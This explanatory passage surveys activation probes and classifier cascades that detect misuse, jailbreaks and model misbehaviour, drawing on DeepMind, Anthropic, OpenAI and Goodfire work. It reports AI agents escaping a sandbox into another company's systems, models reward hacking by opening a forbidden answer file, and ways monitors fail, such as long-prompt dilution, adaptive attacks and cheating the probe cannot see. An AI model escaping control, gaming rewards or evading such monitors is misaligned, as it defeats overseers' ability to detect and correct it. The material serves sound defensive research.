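In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect high-stakes interactions, a broader target than misuse. They call an interaction high-stakes if the context suggests that the model's output or actions could have serious consequences. A patient asking about a dangerous combination of drugs would count, although the patient isn't misusing the model. Such a detector is better suited to choosing which conversations to review more closely than to blocking them.

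The researchers had GPT-4o write the training examples. Its first attempts relied too much on particular words to show how serious a request was, so they had it invent situations first, then write requests for each in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. They removed examples that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, and used a word-counting classifier to find and remove those dominated by giveaway words such as "minor" and "trivial".

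The probes used activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. Each probe assigned scores to tokens and pooled them into one score for the conversation. For a text with just four tokens, scoring 1, 0, 6 and 1, the main methods give quite different results:

| Pooling method | Pooled score |
|---|---|
| Last token | 1 |
| Mean | 2 |
| Highest mean of two neighbouring tokens | 3.5 |
| Softmax (higher scores get exponentially more weight) | 5.9 |
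| Maximum | 6 |

McKenzie and colleagues also tested attention pooling, which uses learned token weights. The attention, softmax and mean probes did best, and the last-token probe consistently did badly. The researchers suggest that the whole conversation often matters for judging the stakes. But last-token probes worked well for plain harmful requests in several of the studies described earlier.

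The probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91 on six outside datasets, including medical notes, conversations about mental health, tool use and attempts to provoke harmful replies. They performed comparably to language-model classifiers with 8 to 12 billion parameters while using about a millionth of the computation. Larger models that were simply prompted to judge the stakes did better.

The results were much weaker at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is good enough to act on users directly, but that a probe could serve as a first filter at a false-positive rate of 20–40%. This filter would still send at least a fifth of harmless traffic to the language-model classifier, so it would save at most about 80% of the compute.

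Even these numbers may overstate the probe's performance. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, and the researchers discarded the test cases it labelled ambiguous. The probe may partly have learned to reproduce GPT-4o's labels rather than detect high stakes, although human annotators largely agreed with those labels. The probe also reacted to single words. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

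Adding 32 labelled examples from the same source as the test data clearly improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed the prompted Llama 3.3 70B, the strongest baseline. The language-model classifiers did not get the same extra training, so the comparison favours the probes.

The researchers also built a cascade that sends the conversations with scores closest to the median to a second detector, then averages the two detectors' scores. With a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as the second detector, escalating 40% of conversations did as well as running it on all of them. But half the conversations in the test sets were high-stakes, so the median was close to the boundary between the two classes. If only 1% of real traffic were high-stakes, the median conversation would be an ordinary one, and this rule would mostly escalate conversations that are clearly harmless. A provider would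 instead have to choose a range of scores near the boundary to escalate.

### How a long prompt hides a short request

Real traffic can also contain prompts far longer than those used to train a probe. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind researchers trained probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They used labelled attacks and harmless prompts, including legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. Nearly all the training text was short, but some test prompts placed a short harmful request in a very large body of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

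A linear probe with mean pooling missed 99% of the long attacks, compared with 14% of the short ones. To see why, suppose that each token of a 50-token harmful request scores 5, each ordinary token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm if the mean is above 0. With 50 ordinary tokens around the request, the mean is

$$\frac{50 \times 5 + 50 \times (-1)}{100} = 2$$

and the probe raises an alarm. With 900,000 ordinary tokens around the same request, the mean is almost exactly −1, so the probe treats the prompt as harmless. The evidence at the 50 tokens hasn't changed, but the mean hides it.

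Attention pooling delays this problem rather than solving it. Suppose the probe has learned to give each token of the harmful request $e^5 = 148$ times the weight of an ordinary token. In the short prompt, the request then gets 99% of the total weight. In the long one, it gets only 0.8%, because there are so many ordinary tokens. The attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks. (The researchers write that attention pooling causes too many alarms on long inputs, but in their main results this probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts.)

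Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. Suppose each stretch of 10 harmless tokens has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold. A harmless 1,000-token prompt has 100 such stretches and a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm, while a harmless 900,000-token prompt has 90,000 stretches and a 59% chance.

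### Pooling in short windows

The DeepMind researchers tried several designs between these extremes. One, called MultiMax, learns several scoring directions, takes the highest token score along each and adds the results. The design they selected for further tests uses attention pooling within windows of 10 tokens and then takes the highest window score:

$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

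Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $a_j$ is its attention weight. The selected probe repeats this with 10 separately learned sets of scores and weights. A short harmful request can fill a whole window however long the prompt is, and a single odd token affects the result less than it would with a plain maximum.

The table compares these designs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received a prompt asking it to classify each input:

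| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 15.3% |
| Attention in 10-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% |
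| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% |

The windowed probe did nearly as well on long prompts as an attention probe trained on them. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, partly because the activations did not fit in the accelerators' memory. The pooling method also mattered far more than the random starting point for training. The researchers trained each probe from 100 starting points, and the gain from the best design over the mean-pooled linear probe was more than 13 times the typical gain from choosing a good starting point.

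They also ran AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly modifies programs and keeps those that score well. After about 2,500 attempts, it found designs that also take maxima over tokens. Its best design performed about as well as the windowed probe.

### What the Gemini probes still miss

The windowed probe solved the length problem but still had high error rates on other inputs. It missed 26% of attacks spread over several conversation turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten to disguise them. It also flagged 7% of harmless single questions about security and 11% of harmless security conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer of both kinds of attack (14% and 21%) but flagged about twice as many of the harmless security prompts.

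The researchers compared detectors using a single error score that weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Flash had an error of 2.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.2% and the windowed probe 2.6%. Flash and Pro did better than every probe in the main results, although the researchers write that one of their probes outperformed all the language models. The probes' error was close to that of Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

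The best results came from a cascade with two thresholds. The system accepts the probe's classification if the score is very low or very high, and sends the prompt to Flash if the score lies in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either detector alone, though the uncertainty ranges are wide. Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, always checks high scores with a second classifier. Accepting high probe scores without that check saves computation, but leaves the probe's highest-scoring false alarms uncorrected.

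DeepMind researchers report that their findings informed the successful deployment of probes against cyber misuse in Gemini. Their study covers only probes on users' inputs, so it doesn't show how well probes would detect a harmful reply as the model writes it. Inputs optimised against a detector can evade it, and the researchers acknowledge that their techniques do little to stop attacks that adapt to the defence.

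### Reading the prompt and reply together

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ also monitors replies to stop jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier version used one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply alone. Some attacks produced replies that looked harmless without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore introduced an exchange classifier, which processes the reply together with the prompt and updates its classification as the model writes.

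The production system does this in two stages. A linear probe scores every exchange using activations from all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

For example, if the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −1, the final score is 0.65, so the probe still influences the decision after it has escalated an exchange.

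On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to break the safeguards, a probe on every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of attacks at a threshold that refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Probes on fewer layers consistently did worse. HERALD, described earlier, had gained little from using many layers, but it took only one projection from each, while Anthropic's probe can use every coordinate. The probe's results support combining layers, though they don't show whether the order of the layers matters.

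Like the weakly supervised probes described earlier, this one learns from labels on whole exchanges, although it has to judge a reply before it is finished. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless questions and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on the shared opening, because that opening appears once with each label. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time and weighted the training error at token $t$ in proportion to

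$$e^{\bar{z}_t}$$

where $\bar{z}_t$ is the averaged score. A position with a score of 4 gets $e^8$, or about 3,000, times the weight of one with a score of −4. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score at almost no cost, as long as it gives a high score where the harm appears. In harmless conversations, the same weighting heavily penalises the highest scores. This suits a system in which one alarm is enough to stop a reply.

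In tests on the same red-team exchanges, the probe nearly matched the Haiku-based classifier and beat a classifier about a third of that size, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers, even though running both classifiers takes more compute. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the Haiku-based classifier's than the smaller classifier's were. This is some evidence that the probe and the Haiku-based classifier make different mistakes, which a cascade needs to reduce false alarms.

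### Cost, refusals and attempts to break the system

Cunningham and colleagues compared four generations of the system, expressing costs relative to the first. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets useful answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions. An answer is useful if it meets at least half as many grading criteria as one from an unguarded model.

| System | Relative cost | Traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
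|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. Part of that saving came from updating the classifier and how it runs, which had already cut its compute by a factor of three without probes or cascades. The probe accounts for the drop from 27.8 to 3.5, which matches the factor of eight in the worked cascade.

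Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate during a month-long shadow deployment on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, which recorded what the system would have done without acting on it. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this rate with the 0.38% published for an earlier system. But the first system in their comparison refused only 0.073%, and the two intermediate ones refused less than the final one. The main achievement is therefore using very little compute at a similar refusal rate. Even at 0.05%, a million exchanges would lead to 500 refusals, and if only 100 exchanges were harmful, at least 400 of those refusals would be mistakes.

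The red-team results are encouraging but rest on few successful attacks. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities. If the attempts were independent, the chance of finding one or none at that rate would be about 12%. At the rate for the cascade of two classifiers, the expected number is only 1.7, so finding a single vulnerability is no real sign of improvement over the cascade. The tests also changed, with different models behind the safeguards and new questions and rewards for the later systems.

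In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning one attack that got useful answers to all eight questions. Nobody found one for the cascade of two classifiers during its own bounty programme either, but expert testers outside that programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade with considerable effort and automated tools. Failing to find one in a single round of testing is therefore only moderate evidence that none exists.

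### Monitoring the model's own behaviour

Companies have also begun using probes to catch models that misbehave even when no user is misusing them. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI uses activation probes as the first layer of its monitoring system for frontier reinforcement learning runs, evaluations and internal use of its coding tool Codex. Other models then review the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript to judge whether a person needs to intervene. When OpenAI replayed a July 2026 incident in which its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face's systems, the new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. This is weak evidence that the probes would catch unfamiliar misbehaviour, because the replay tested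 the whole system on an incident OpenAI already knew about.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for a narrower problem, reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score on a task by cheating. It reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour. Goodfire has since used such signals during training too. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes an experiment that gave models maths puzzles to solve and a file of answers they were told not to open. When training rewarded only correct answers, the models learned to open the file almost every time. Goodfire says that using a probe to penalise the models sharply reduces cheating, but it has tested this only on models about 1/300 the size of frontier systems.

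Penalizing a model during training when a probe detects cheating makes it harder to trust the same probe as a monitor afterwards. The model could reduce the penalty by cheating less or by cheating in a way that the probe doesn't detect, and the probe's score would fall in both cases. Counting how often the model actually cheats, for example by opening a forbidden file, would distinguish the two.
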